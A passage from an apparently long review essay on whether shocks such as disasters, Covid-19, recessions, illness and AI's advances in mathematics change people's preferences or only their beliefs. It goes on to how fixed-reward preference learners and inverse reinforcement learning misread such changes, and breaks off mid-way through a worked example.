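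In Burkina Faso, the pandemic seemed to make women more cautious when they stood to gain and less cautious when they stood to lose. IZA's *How Covid changed women's risk aversion* (2023) describes research by Delphine Boutin and colleagues on women in informal jobs in Ouagadougou, the capital. The researchers interviewed 871 women in January 2020, before the pandemic, and again in June, after the lockdown measures had ended. The women's aversion to risk rose by 12% in hypothetical lotteries with possible gains and fell by 47% in those with possible losses. Both changes were almost as large among the 366 women interviewed again in January 2022.

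A learner with a single number for each woman's appetite for risk could not represent this. The women who worried most about the economy changed most, while actually losing a job or falling ill made no significant difference. This suggests that fear caused the change, although it is odd for fear to have the same effect 18 months later. The study had no unaffected group, so something else that happened in Ouagadougou in those two years might also be responsible.

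Goossens and Knoef (2025), in *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, looked for much quicker changes. They surveyed Dutch people daily in March and December 2020, asking them to divide €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment. Across twenty such decisions, they varied the interest rate, the dates and the chance that the later payment would come. From each person's choices, they estimated risk aversion (γ), patience and the extra weight given to the present.

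Median risk aversion (γ) was almost the same in March (1.687) and December (1.688). Within each month, though, people were more averse to risk and more patient when national Covid-19 hospital admissions rose faster, a pattern that comparing the two medians misses. A two-standard-deviation increase in the daily change in admissions was associated with a rise in γ to 1.774 and a fall in the median yearly discount rate, the return people want for waiting, from 2.3% to 0.8%.

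Although its measurements were daily, the study mostly compares different people who answered on different days. Its 2,266 measurements came from 2,020 people, only 246 of whom answered twice. The estimates for risk were similar in size among these 246 people, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Everyone who answered on a given day had also heard the same hospital figures. There were only 53 survey days, and the main analysis allowed for the same person answering twice but not for similarities among people answering on the same day, so it may overstate how certain the result is. When the 30 days of March are treated as 30 observations, the correlations with hospital admissions are between 0.35 and 0.42, which is only suggestive evidence.

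Simpler questions about risk and patience showed no change. Goossens and Knoef think these questions were too coarse. They may be right, but Bagaïni and colleagues found self-ratings far more reliable than tasks, so the simpler questions deserve some weight. Even if the daily movements are real, they are temporary shifts rather than preference changes.

### Recessions, wars and early adulthood

Some economists think that recessions can affect people for the rest of their lives. *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2025) reviews research on shocks to whole societies. Economists prefer to study these because personal shocks such as illness and job loss affect some kinds of people more than others, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect.

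The review sets out three hypotheses about how attitude change varies with age. Under the impressionable-years hypothesis, people form their core attitudes in early adulthood, roughly between 18 and 25, and change little afterwards. Under the increasing-persistence hypothesis, people gradually become harder to change as they get older. Under the lifelong-openness hypothesis, people remain open to change throughout their lives.

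To test these, researchers need to separate the effect of a recession from that of everything else a generation lived through. Giuliano and Spilimbergo did this in their earlier work by comparing Americans of the same age who grew up in different regions, only some of which were in recession. People who had lived through a severe recession in their youth were less supportive of redistribution and more likely to vote for the right. The effect was small, with one standard deviation more exposure to recession lowering voting for Democratic presidential candidates by 0.017 standard deviations.

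Giuliano and Spilimbergo published an earlier version of this work in 2014, in which recessions moved young people to the left. They retracted it when the results could not be replicated. In the new version, which uses more years and countries, recessions moved young people to the right. The economists point out that both versions support the importance of the early years. But the direction of the effect depended heavily on the data and analysis, so the finding about its timing also deserves caution.

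Other research does support an effect of age. During an economic crisis in Israel's kibbutzim (collective farms), members of all ages moved to the political right at first, but only younger members stayed there. A study of about 65,000 people in 75 countries found that those who had experienced a recession in their impressionable years were less prosocial later, mostly because they were less willing to repay kindness. Their altruism and trust did not change significantly.

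Changes in belief could produce the same pattern even if young people aren't especially open to change. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel argue that people learn about the economy mainly from what they have lived through. If someone gave every year of her life equal weight, one terrible year would make up a twentieth of her evidence at age 20 and a sixtieth at age 60. It would change her expectations three times as much at 20, and she might act on those expectations for decades, even if what she wanted stayed the same.

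War seems to make people more cooperative towards their own group. Michal Bauer and colleagues pooled 16 studies of people exposed to wartime violence and found that cooperation rose by 0.08 standard deviations overall. Cooperation with members of a person's own group rose by 0.25 standard deviations, and there was no significant effect on cooperation with outsiders. Few researchers have followed people for long after a war or compared its effects at different ages.

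The first lockdowns of 2020 raised trust in government by about 3% in western Europe. But long after earlier severe epidemics, people who had lived through them in their impressionable years trusted their government less, by about five percentage points at the highest level of exposure. Perhaps people rally behind a government in an emergency and later blame it for how things went, or Covid-19 and the earlier epidemics may have had different effects.

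Giuliano and Spilimbergo conclude that shocks have long-lasting effects on preferences and beliefs. That may be right for political attitudes that people form in youth, but it is too strong for attitudes to risk after disasters. Changes in those attitudes sometimes vanish within a year, and most studies don't follow people long enough to show whether the changes last.

### Why the studies disagree

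Some of the disagreement about direction may come from researchers studying different countries. Kiely and Sugastti describe a pattern, first noted by another team, in which natural disasters usually make people in rich countries bolder and people in poor countries more cautious. Insurance and government aid might explain it, since a family that expects help can take more risks. But survivors of the 2004 tsunami in Indonesia were briefly bolder, which doesn't fit the pattern. The pandemic results don't fit either, since Guatemalan farmers became more willing to take risks and Dutch people seemed less willing on the worst days.

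People's willingness to take risks may also depend on what they have lost. They may see a gamble as a threat to what they have if their house is still standing, but as a chance to get something back if they have lost it. The women in Ouagadougou became more cautious about gains and bolder about losses, so this difference in how people see a gamble could produce opposite results in two villages. Seeing a gamble as a chance to recover losses might also explain why people who had fled New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina chose riskier gambles soon afterwards, although the researchers who tested them suggested mental stress as the cause.

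The studies probably also disagree because they used different measures. Beine's team counted tokens in a game, Kiely and Sugastti used a self-rating, and Boutin's team used imaginary lotteries. Results from such measures barely match even in ordinary times, so two teams could easily reach different conclusions about the same earthquake. Small samples and noisy games also produce some large effects by chance, and surprising results are easier to publish than unsurprising ones.

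Studies disagree about how long caution lasts partly because they differ in what they count as one event. The typhoon study followed a single storm. Other researchers combine many disasters over many years, so some of the lasting caution they report could come from people who were hit again. Conditions after a disaster also vary. If people are cautious because their savings are gone or their roof leaks, the caution should fade as they rebuild, which fits the role that Thamarapani and Rockmore give to recovery efforts. Someone who never recovers her losses could stay cautious for a decade without any change in her preferences.

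### Preferences, beliefs and the need for cash

Giuliano and Spilimbergo warn that survey questions usually don't separate preferences from beliefs. If a woman says after a flood that she is less willing to take risks, she may dislike uncertainty more than she did. Or she may dislike it as much as before but now think the next flood is coming soon. A third team studying floods and earthquakes in Indonesia attributed people's extra caution to this kind of belief.

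Malmendier and Nagel made one of the few attempts to distinguish changes in preferences from changes in beliefs, using American surveys from 1960 to 2007. People who had lived through high returns on either shares or bonds were more likely to own that asset, but no more likely to own the other. A change in their general taste for risk shouldn't be limited to one asset. People also expected future returns to be about half a percentage point higher for every extra point of past returns. So beliefs explain at least part of the change, though Malmendier and Nagel couldn't rule out a change in preferences as well.

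Beine and colleagues argue that their game avoids the problem, because everybody knew that the chance of winning was 50% and an earthquake couldn't alter it. That deals with beliefs about the odds, but not with how badly people needed the money. Suppose a woman's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her spare cash, w, including the 1,000 lek from the interviewer. She chooses how much to gamble, k, to maximise

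$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(w + 2k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(w - k)$$

The best choice is k = w/4. If she has 600 lek of her own to spare, w is 1,600 and she gambles 400 lek, or 40 tokens. If she has since spent the 600 lek on repairs, w is 1,000 and she gambles 25 tokens. These invented sums reproduce nearly all of the fall the researchers observed in Tirana, even though her preferences don't change.

The researchers point out that the earthquakes had similar effects on people with incomes above and below the median. This counts against the need for cash as the whole explanation, since poor people should have needed it most. But it isn't conclusive, because someone with a good salary may also have had a large repair bill.

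The lasting change in Guatemala is even less clearly a change in preferences. Castillo and Hernandez call trust and perceived generosity social preferences, but they asked people whether others can be trusted and whether others would help. The answers reflect beliefs about other people. A farmer could come to expect less help from her neighbours and still be just as willing to help them.

Risk, time and social preferences are parameters that economists use to describe choices, and they need not be intrinsic preferences. The γ in the Dutch study, for example, describes how quickly extra money loses value to a person as she gets more of it, and most people want money for what they can do with it. A violinist whose house has fallen down might refuse a gamble she would have accepted a year earlier, while caring about music as much as ever. If she stopped caring about music but kept dividing €10,000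 in the same way, none of these surveys would record the change.

Social preferences come closest to intrinsic ones, because someone may want her neighbours to do well for their own sake. The increase in cooperation within groups after wars could reflect a change in such preferences. But people who have lived through a war also have practical reasons to help those around them, who may be the only people they can rely on if fighting resumes. Anonymous gifts to neighbours who could never repay them would be better evidence of an intrinsic change, particularly if people still gave years after they had stopped expecting another war.

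## Studies of people whose goals become unreachable

Psychologists who study goals can ask the violinist about the music itself. They ask people what they are trying to achieve, how much they want it and how likely they think they are to achieve it. Some ask again months later, when the goal may be out of reach. Many goals are only means to others, but people usually want to finish a marathon or a doctorate partly for its own sake. If they later want it less, that is better evidence about their ends than a change in how they gamble.

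### Letting go of a goal and finding another

Carsten Wrosch, Michael Scheier, Charles Carver and their colleagues study two responses to a goal that has become unreachable. Goal disengagement is withdrawing effort and commitment from the old goal, and goal reengagement is finding, committing to and pursuing another. *The interpersonal benefits of goal adjustment capacities* treats these as independent tendencies, so someone who gives up old goals easily can still have trouble taking up new ones.

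Reengagement doesn't require a new intrinsic preference. According to *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals*, it can mean finding a new path to the same goal, or a new goal that serves the same higher aim. The violinist would count as reengaged if she took up conducting, joined an undemanding amateur quartet or devoted herself to gardening, but only the gardening suggests she wants something new for its own sake.

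Most researchers measure both responses with the Goal Adjustment Scale, which Wrosch's team published in 2003. Respondents report what they usually do when they have to stop pursuing an important goal. Four statements are about letting go, such as finding it easy to reduce one's effort, and six are about finding other meaningful things to pursue. The scale measures how people think they generally react, not whether they have stopped wanting any particular thing. Someone may also score high on letting go because she never wanted her goals very much.

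Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, pooled 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. They found these average correlations:

| | Disengagement | Reengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being (such as life satisfaction) | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.26 |
| Distress (such as depression and anxiety) | −0.12 | −0.21 |
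| Progress towards goals | −0.13 | 0.10 (not significant) |

People who let go of unreachable goals more easily are slightly less distressed but no happier, while those who find new goals are both less distressed and happier. The correlation between letting go and distress is only −0.12, which accounts for about 1.4% of the differences in distress between people. Distress might also make it harder to let go, but Riddell and colleagues found the same correlation when they looked only at experiments and studies that followed people over time. They rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality, partly because studies that found nothing may have gone unpublished.

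Giving up goals and adopting new ones are not always linked to greater well-being. In *Individual differences in goal adjustment*, people who let go of goals more easily had lower self-esteem and less positive emotion. *Regoaling*, a paper on parents of seriously ill children, notes that in some studies new goals helped only people who had trouble giving up old ones, and in others new goals were linked to more distress.

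Low mood may be part of how people let go of goals. Wrosch and Gregory Miller (2009) followed 97 teenage girls over time. Girls with more symptoms of depression at the start became better at letting go of goals, and those who became better at it had fewer symptoms later. This fits a sequence that the psychologist Eric Klinger proposed in the 1970s. *You have to let go sometimes* (Kappes and Schattke, 2022) describes how, in this sequence, a blocked person first tries harder and wants the goal more, then becomes angry, then sad, and finally commits to something else. If Klinger was right, the violinist would want to play more than ever in the weeks after her injury, and a researcher who interviewed her only then would be misled about what she will want in a year.

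People can also stop pursuing a goal without wanting it any less, so effort is a poor measure of whether they still care. Kappes and Schattke describe a survey from early in the pandemic in which over a quarter of participants had stopped pursuing a goal or weren't sure they would continue, but they said they still cared about their goals. Psychologists call a goal "frozen" when someone has withdrawn effort but not commitment. In one study, people with a larger share of frozen goals had more stress, depression and anxiety.

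### Torn between holding on and letting go

Before giving up a goal, people often go through an action crisis. *How self-awareness is connected to less experience of action crises* defines this as a conflict over whether to keep pursuing a goal after the person has invested a lot in it and the prospects have worsened. Veronika Brandstätter and Julia Schüler, who developed the idea, measure it by asking people about setbacks, doubts, procrastination and the urge to quit. An action crisis doesn't always end in quitting, but across seven studies with 3,128 participants, Riddell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between action crises and disengagement.

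An action crisis also seems to change how much people want the goal. Kappes and Schattke report that people in an action crisis often come to see the goal as less attainable and less desirable, and that their well-being tends to rise as they find the goal less desirable. These findings are correlations over time in people's own lives, so other events could have caused both changes.

The lower rating may be accurate. According to the Rubicon model, people weigh a goal's merits with a fairly open mind before they commit to it. Afterwards they concentrate on achieving it and tend to screen out anything that challenges the decision. In an action crisis they start weighing the merits again. A doctoral student who says in her fourth year that a doctorate matters less to her than it did in her second may have changed what she wants. Or she may have stopped ignoring reservations she had before she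 enrolled, in which case her earlier answer was the less accurate one.

People also seem to hold on longer to goals they want for their own sake. Earlier studies found that people have more trouble letting go of goals that fit their interests than of goals they pursue under pressure. The data pooled by Riddell and colleagues support this only loosely. Factors that make a goal more rewarding or easier to pursue, including wanting it for its own sake, were together associated with slightly less disengagement (−0.13), but none showed a reliable association when tested alone.

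### Blocking a goal on purpose

To find out whether losing access to a goal makes people want it less, researchers have to decide at random who loses it. Rühs, Greve and Kappes (2022), in *Inducing and blocking the goal to belong in an experimental setting*, gave 180 people a new goal and then blocked it for half of them. Participants joined small anonymous groups online, chatted about what they had in common and played a ball-tossing game. In a second game, the researchers secretly programmed the other players to stop throwing the ball to half of the participants.

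The excluded participants then thought they had less chance of belonging to the group and wanted to belong less. Their desire fell further while they worked alone on simple tasks, and their well-being largely recovered. But among the measures of well-being, changes in desire were related only to changes in negative feelings, so the experiment gives limited support to the idea that people feel better because they want the goal less.

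Participants who were left out may also have learned that the group was unfriendly. That is a good reason not to want the group's company, and their deeper preference for friendly company may be unchanged. A computer fault that ended the game would have blocked the goal without giving participants any reason to dislike the group.

Kappes and Schattke describe an experiment by Mayer and Freund that comes closer to this. Participants had two goals that competed for their time and withdrew effort from one of them. Some gave it up for good, while others put it aside and expected to return to it. Both groups came to value the neglected goal less, but the drop was larger among people who couldn't return to it. People learn nothing about how good a goal is from hearing that they can't return to it, so new information about the goal probably doesn't explain the difference.

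Some people who had put the goal aside resumed it when they got the chance. They had hardly lowered their opinion of it, whereas those who didn't resume it had lowered theirs about as much as the people who had lost the goal permanently. Those who resumed it had also valued the two goals more equally from the beginning, which may explain why they went back. The evidence for both groups consists of people's own ratings, and it would take a much longer study to show that the goal had lost its value for good.

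### New answers to the question of how life is going

Serious illness can put many goals out of reach at once, yet doctors have long noticed that patients often rate their lives higher than their condition would suggest. This may be due to response shift, a change in what people mean by their answers. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* distinguishes three kinds. In recalibration, people use the scale differently. After experiencing severe pain, for example, a patient may rate a pain 4 out of 10 that she would once have rated 7. In reprioritisation, people change how much importance they give to different parts of life. In reconceptualisation, the question comes to mean something else to them, as when a patient learns to count physical symptoms as part of depression.

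Only reprioritisation looks like a preference change, so researchers have to separate it from recalibration. This is hard because, as *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points out, self-reports have no outside standard of known accuracy, only the patient's own.

One method, the then-test, asks patients after treatment to rate their earlier health again. Suppose a woman rates her health at 70 out of 100 before an operation and at 70 six months after it. She seems not to have changed. But if she now rates her earlier health at 85, her standard has moved:

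$$\underbrace{70 - 70}_{\text{apparent change}} = \underbrace{(70 - 85)}_{\text{change by today's standard}} + \underbrace{(85 - 70)}_{\text{recalibration}}$$

By today's standard her health has fallen by 15 points, and recalibration has hidden the fall. *Item response theory and factor analysis* describes a study that used this method with 381 breast cancer patients. The study found recalibration on 11 of 22 aspects of quality of life six months after surgery. In retrospect, patients with a high quality of life tended to rate it slightly lower, and those with a low quality of life tended to rate it higher. But random error alone would produce the same pattern, as it can in repeated tests of risk-taking. Patients might also misremember how they felt.

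To look for reprioritisation, researchers can estimate how much each part of life contributes to people's overall rating at different times:

$$Q_{it} = a_t + \sum_k w_{kt}\, D_{kit} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $Q_{it}$ is person i's overall rating of her life at time t, $D_{kit}$ is her rating of one part of it, such as work or family, and $w_{kt}$ is the weight of that part. The term $a_t$ captures a general rise or fall in ratings, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise. If the weight of work falls from 0.6 to 0.3 after an illness while the weight of family rises, people's priorities seem to have changed. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* classes methods of this kind as group-level analyses, so they can't show whose priorities changed. A change in weights may also be instrumental. For example, someone may care more about mobility after a stroke because she now needs it to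 see her grandchildren.

*Response shifting* combines 14 studies that used interviews and similar methods to collect patients' own accounts. Some patients had shifted their priorities to make up for what poor health had taken from them. Others had to change their goals because the effects of treatment were so severe, and they may still have wanted what they wanted before.

*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* reviewed 150 studies, of which 130 (87%) found at least one response shift. However, these studies tested 4,868 possible effects, or about 32 each, and found a shift in only 793 (16%). Even if nobody's answers had shifted, a study with 32 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have an 81% chance of finding at least one shift. The 87% figure is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. But 16% is about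 three times the expected rate of false alarms, so at least some of the shifts are probably real.

### Pay, security and interesting work

People who lose a job or start work in a recession may also change what they want from work, perhaps coming to want most what they had to go without. Maria Cotofan and colleagues found some support for this in "Macroeconomic Conditions When Young Shape Job Preferences for Life" (2023), which compares Americans who grew up in richer and poorer times and places. People who were young adults in a recession gave higher priority to income for the rest of their lives, while those who were young in a boom cared more about meaningful work.

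The survey asked people to rank job features, including income, security and a feeling of accomplishment. When income moves up a ranking, something else has to move down, so the result doesn't show that anyone lost interest in meaningful work. Someone who remembers a recession may also want savings only because she expects another one.

Conversely, people may come to value whatever their job gives them. Jeylan Mortimer and Jon Lorence surveyed men graduating from the University of Michigan and again ten years later. In their 1979 report, men with more autonomy at work came to care more about interesting work, and those with higher incomes came to care more about pay. The men may have discovered these preferences through experience, or they may have persuaded themselves to like what they had.

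The two studies don't strictly conflict, because one is about conditions in early adulthood and the other about the rewards of a career. Neither followed people through the loss of a job. To learn whether unemployment changes what people want from work, researchers would need to have them rate the importance of each feature of a job separately before the loss, during unemployment and once they were safely back in work. If people became more concerned with pay but the increase disappeared once their bills were paid, it would look like a need for money, as in the gambling game in Tirana.

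### Young mathematicians and AI

In 2026 AI systems solved several famous problems in mathematics, and many young mathematicians began to reconsider their careers. That October, three MIT researchers, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. It asked whether, over the previous couple of months, they had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, about 70% said less likely and 9% said more likely.

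The question was about probability, so a student who loves mathematics as much as ever would also answer "fallen" if she expected fewer jobs. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76% of those who answered a question about job prospects thought AI would make it harder to get a tenure-track academic post. Some reports nevertheless treated the answers as a loss of interest in the career. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), an article in Chinese, describes them as a falling willingness to stay.

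The survey also found that 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated. Motivation depends on what people expect as well as on what they value, so this result is ambiguous too. Most respondents had considered changing their plans because of AI, but few had decided to. Many of them may be in an action crisis, although the survey wasn't designed to measure one.

DeepTech reports that most respondents had chosen mathematics to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, and that solving problems came third. More than half said they would rather leave mathematics in a future where AI finds the proofs and people only do "proof digestion", which means working out what the proofs mean and explaining them to others.

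This answer is surprising from people who put understanding first, since digesting a proof is a way of understanding it. One respondent compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound and anyone can walk across, but people who have never touched the rock in the valley won't know why the bridge has to be there. If most respondents feel this way, they want understanding that they reach through their own search, and they wanted it before AI could do the searching. Others objected for practical reasons, doubting that anyone would pay for proof digestion and expecting AI to take over that work too.

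The researchers could separate these objections by asking whether respondents would accept a secure, well-paid job digesting proofs. Those who still said no would be objecting to the work itself. The survey can't show whether anyone's aims have changed, because the researchers asked about them only once. The respondents also volunteered, and unhappy people may have been keener to take part.

### Sour grapes

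In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable, and used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust to what is possible. He was arguing against the utilitarian idea that a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants. If a government closed every orchestra and the musicians stopped wanting to play, their wants would be satisfied again, but Elster thought this would not justify the policy.

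Elster objected to adaptive preferences but not to character planning, in which a person deliberately shapes her own desires, as the Stoics recommended. Wanting what he can't have hurts the fox, and this changes his mind without his noticing. Elster thought people in the fox's position usually belittle what they have lost, whereas those who plan their characters learn to value what they still have.

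Elster also suggested a test. A preference that changed only because an option disappeared should change back when the option returns, but one that changed because the person learned from experience should not, since people can't easily unlearn what they know. In 2006 Dylan Smith, Peter Ubel and colleagues compared people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, with people whose colostomies had been reversed. The former patients put a lower value on life with a colostomy than the current patients did, although both groups had lived with one. This could be the reversal Elster described, but the former patients may also have misremembered how they felt.

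Other philosophers have defended adaptive preferences. In "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009), Donald Bruckner argues that it often makes sense to want things within reach, and that a preference gives someone a good reason to act if she would endorse it on reflection, whatever its origin. For example, a violinist who can never play again will be unhappy to no purpose if she longs only for the orchestra. Elizabeth Barnes, in "Disability and Adaptive Preference" (2009), adds that people who dismiss a disabled person's satisfaction with her life as adaptive often assume from the start that disability makes a life worse. To distrust her, they need a reason that doesn't depend on that assumption.

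I find both replies partly persuasive, but neither removes Elster's worry. Someone whose wants had shrunk without her noticing might sincerely endorse them on reflection. Evidence that people feel better after letting go doesn't help either, since the fox presumably felt better too. How the change came about matters more, as does whether it would last if the old option returned. The violinist faces that test when she is offered her old seat. A permanently injured musician never gets such an offer, and a mathematician who now says she never cared about finding proofs herself can't return to a time when people had to find them.

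## What a fixed-preference learner gets wrong in theory

A learner that fits one fixed reward function to Aesop's fox can't represent that he stopped wanting the grapes when he couldn't reach them. If he had instead tasted the grapes and found them sour, a fixed reward function could still be right, because only his beliefs would have changed.

### One score for two groups

Suppose a travel website learns from choices like those in Liu's first study, where 65% of uninterrupted participants and 84% of interrupted ones chose the park with waterfalls. With β set to 1, the two-option formula converts a share p into a reward difference Δ:

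$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.62, \qquad \ln\frac{0.84}{0.16} \approx 1.66$$

If the website pools two equally large groups, the combined share choosing the waterfalls is 74.5%, and the website infers a difference of 1.07, which describes neither group. Different people made the two sets of choices in Liu's study, so this example shows a learner pooling its users, not one person changing.

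The error matters when the website has to weigh the waterfalls against something else, such as a new entrance fee that lowers the park's reward by 1. With the fee, the uninterrupted hikers should lean towards the other park, since 0.62 − 1 = −0.38, while the interrupted ones should still prefer the waterfalls. But the website calculates 1.07 − 1 = 0.07 and sends everyone to the waterfalls.

The pooled figure also doesn't match the average of the two differences, which is 1.14. The gap is small here but can be much larger. If three quarters of users preferred the waterfalls by 5 and a quarter preferred the boulders by 5, about 74.7% would choose the waterfalls, almost the same share as before, but the average difference would be 2.5. For this reason, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, conclude that nobody can learn people's average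 reward from anonymous choices.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data. It proves that, when there is hidden context, the learned reward ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average chance of winning a comparison with the other options. Hidden context can be the date as well as the identity of the person answering, so the result also applies to one person before and after a disruption, if the learner ignores when she made each choice.

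The option with the highest Borda count may be one that hardly anybody wants much. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user, who assign these rewards to summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

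Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but narrowly win the most comparisons, because counting wins doesn't measure how strongly people feel. The three types of reader could also be one reader at different times. She likes long summaries in ordinary weeks, wants short ones while her mother is in hospital, and hardly cares when she is on holiday. A learner trained without the dates of her comparisons would give her medium summaries all year, which suit her only on holiday.

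The ranking can also depend on which options people were shown. In another example from the same paper, two answers swap places when a third makes up 4% of the alternatives shown instead of 2%, even though each person's preferences are the same in both cases.

More anonymous comparisons don't solve this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that comparisons between two answers can't reveal hidden types of user, and that learners need rankings of at least three answers. Shirali and colleagues found that pairing each judgement with another by the same user helps. For a learner that serves one person, the obvious first step is to record the date of each choice and anything that had just disrupted her routine.

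### A quicker route or a nicer one

Dated records would show that a commuter changed her route after a strike, but not why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her usual route takes 35 minutes, she believes another takes 40, and each minute costs her 0.2 units of reward. The new route's advantage is

$$\Delta = 0.2 \times (35 - \text{believed minutes}) + \text{extra pleasantness}$$

After the strike, she might believe the new route takes only 30 minutes. Or she might still believe it takes 40 minutes but have come to enjoy the view as much as she would enjoy saving 10 minutes, which is worth 2 units.

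| | Believed minutes | Extra pleasantness | Δ | Chance of taking the new route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the strike | 40 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| After it, new belief | 30 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| After it, new taste | 40 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| New belief, then told it takes 40 | 40 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| New taste, then told it takes 40 | 40 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

Her choices are the same under both explanations until somebody tells her the true travel time. A learner that allows for new beliefs but holds tastes fixed must attribute the switch to a false belief. If she really likes the view, an assistant built on that learner might steer her back to a route she no longer prefers. A learner that ignores beliefs can make the opposite mistake and keep sending a misinformed commuter on a slower route that she likes no better than the old one.

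Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes her false beliefs, biases and forgetfulness. They prove that any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The commuter may want nothing, and would take the same trains whatever she wanted. She may want, at each moment, to do exactly what she does. Or she may want the opposite and get everything wrong.

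A preference for simplicity doesn't rule out these absurd explanations, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were, which takes a lot of extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple, and argue less formally that the sensible ones are complicated. The losses could also be large, because whatever the machine does, at least one reward function that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible.

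More observation can't help, because the proof assumes that the machine knows what the person would do in every situation. Telling the commuter the true time is a good test only if she believes it and hearing it doesn't spoil her pleasure in the view. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and say that designers have to supply them. People constantly make assumptions like these about each other and mostly agree on them, so the result doesn't make value learning hopeless. But whether the machine reports a change in taste depends on the designer's assumptions as well as the data.

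### What a disruption can reveal

Some ambiguity remains even if the designer knows exactly how a person turns wants into choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study someone who makes the best choices apart from some random variation. They show that the following reward function fits her behaviour for any choice of v:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

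Here π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in situation s, and T gives the probability of each situation s′ that could follow. The number λ measures how random her choices are, and γ measures how much she cares about the future. The function v gives the value of a situation, which is everything she can expect to gain from that point on. Her behaviour does not constrain v at all, so an observer can suppose that the violinist practises because she enjoys it, or because it leads to concerts, and adjust v to fit.

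The ambiguity can affect what a machine should do. The formula assumes exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces the weight of a reward by the same proportion. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that for people who discount in other ways, two reward functions can produce identical behaviour but imply different best plans for someone who discounts exponentially.

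A disruption can remove some of this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that if someone acts on the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, an observer who knows how they behave in both can recover the function up to a constant. Suppose a stagehands' strike cancels every concert for a season. If the violinist keeps practising as much as before, she evidently likes practising, but if she stops, she was doing it for the concerts.

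Learners can do better if they design the disruptions. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a learner that can place a person in any environment needs only a few environments to remove this kind of ambiguity. Real disruptions may not differ from normal life in a useful way. For example, a strike that delays every route by the same amount doesn't show which one a commuter likes. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out exactly how two environments have to differ when the learner watches one expert in each.

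All these results require the reward function to stay the same in every environment. Suppose the violinist used to love practising but lost her taste for music during the season without concerts. The learner would infer from her stopping that she had only ever practised for the concerts, which would be wrong about both her past and her present. With a rich enough record, a designer might notice that no single reward function fits both seasons well, but a learner that only finds the best fit would return a compromise between the two.

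In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made the related argument that a model fitted to people's behaviour under one government policy may fail under another, because people adapt to the new policy. Cao and colleagues cite his argument as a reason to look for people's actual rewards instead of any reward function that reproduces their behaviour. A strike or an injury is the kind of change that makes such a function predict badly.

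### Means mistaken for ends

Many learners don't try to distinguish people's goals from the things they expect will help achieve them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that gives vegetables a high reward in both cases mistakes a means for an end in the second.

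Marklund and colleagues ask how bad a small mistake of this kind can be. Let r be the true reward of a situation and V its value, which includes everything the person expects to follow from it. The learner uses a mixture, up to scale and a constant:

$$\hat r = (1-\delta)\, r + \delta V$$

The number δ is the degree of conflation. (The paper uses β, which already stands for something else here.) At δ = 0 the learner has the true reward, and at δ = 1 it has completely mistaken value for reward.

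Their test case has three situations, illustrated here with the violinist and invented numbers. She waits for a booking, which takes 100 days on average and is worth 0 a day. Then she rehearses, which is worth −1 a day. The concert is worth 100, and afterwards she goes back to waiting. An assistant runs her diary, and on each rehearsal day it can either send her to the concert or book another rehearsal.

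If it always sends her on, she earns about 0.97 a day in the long run, by a formula that Marklund and colleagues (2025) derive in an extended version of the paper. But once she is rehearsing, a concert is close. Her position is therefore worth about 97 more than waiting, even though rehearsal itself is unpleasant. If the assistant's reward function is 97% true reward and 3% value, it scores a day of rehearsal at

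$$0.97 \times (-1) + 0.03 \times 97 \approx 1.9$$

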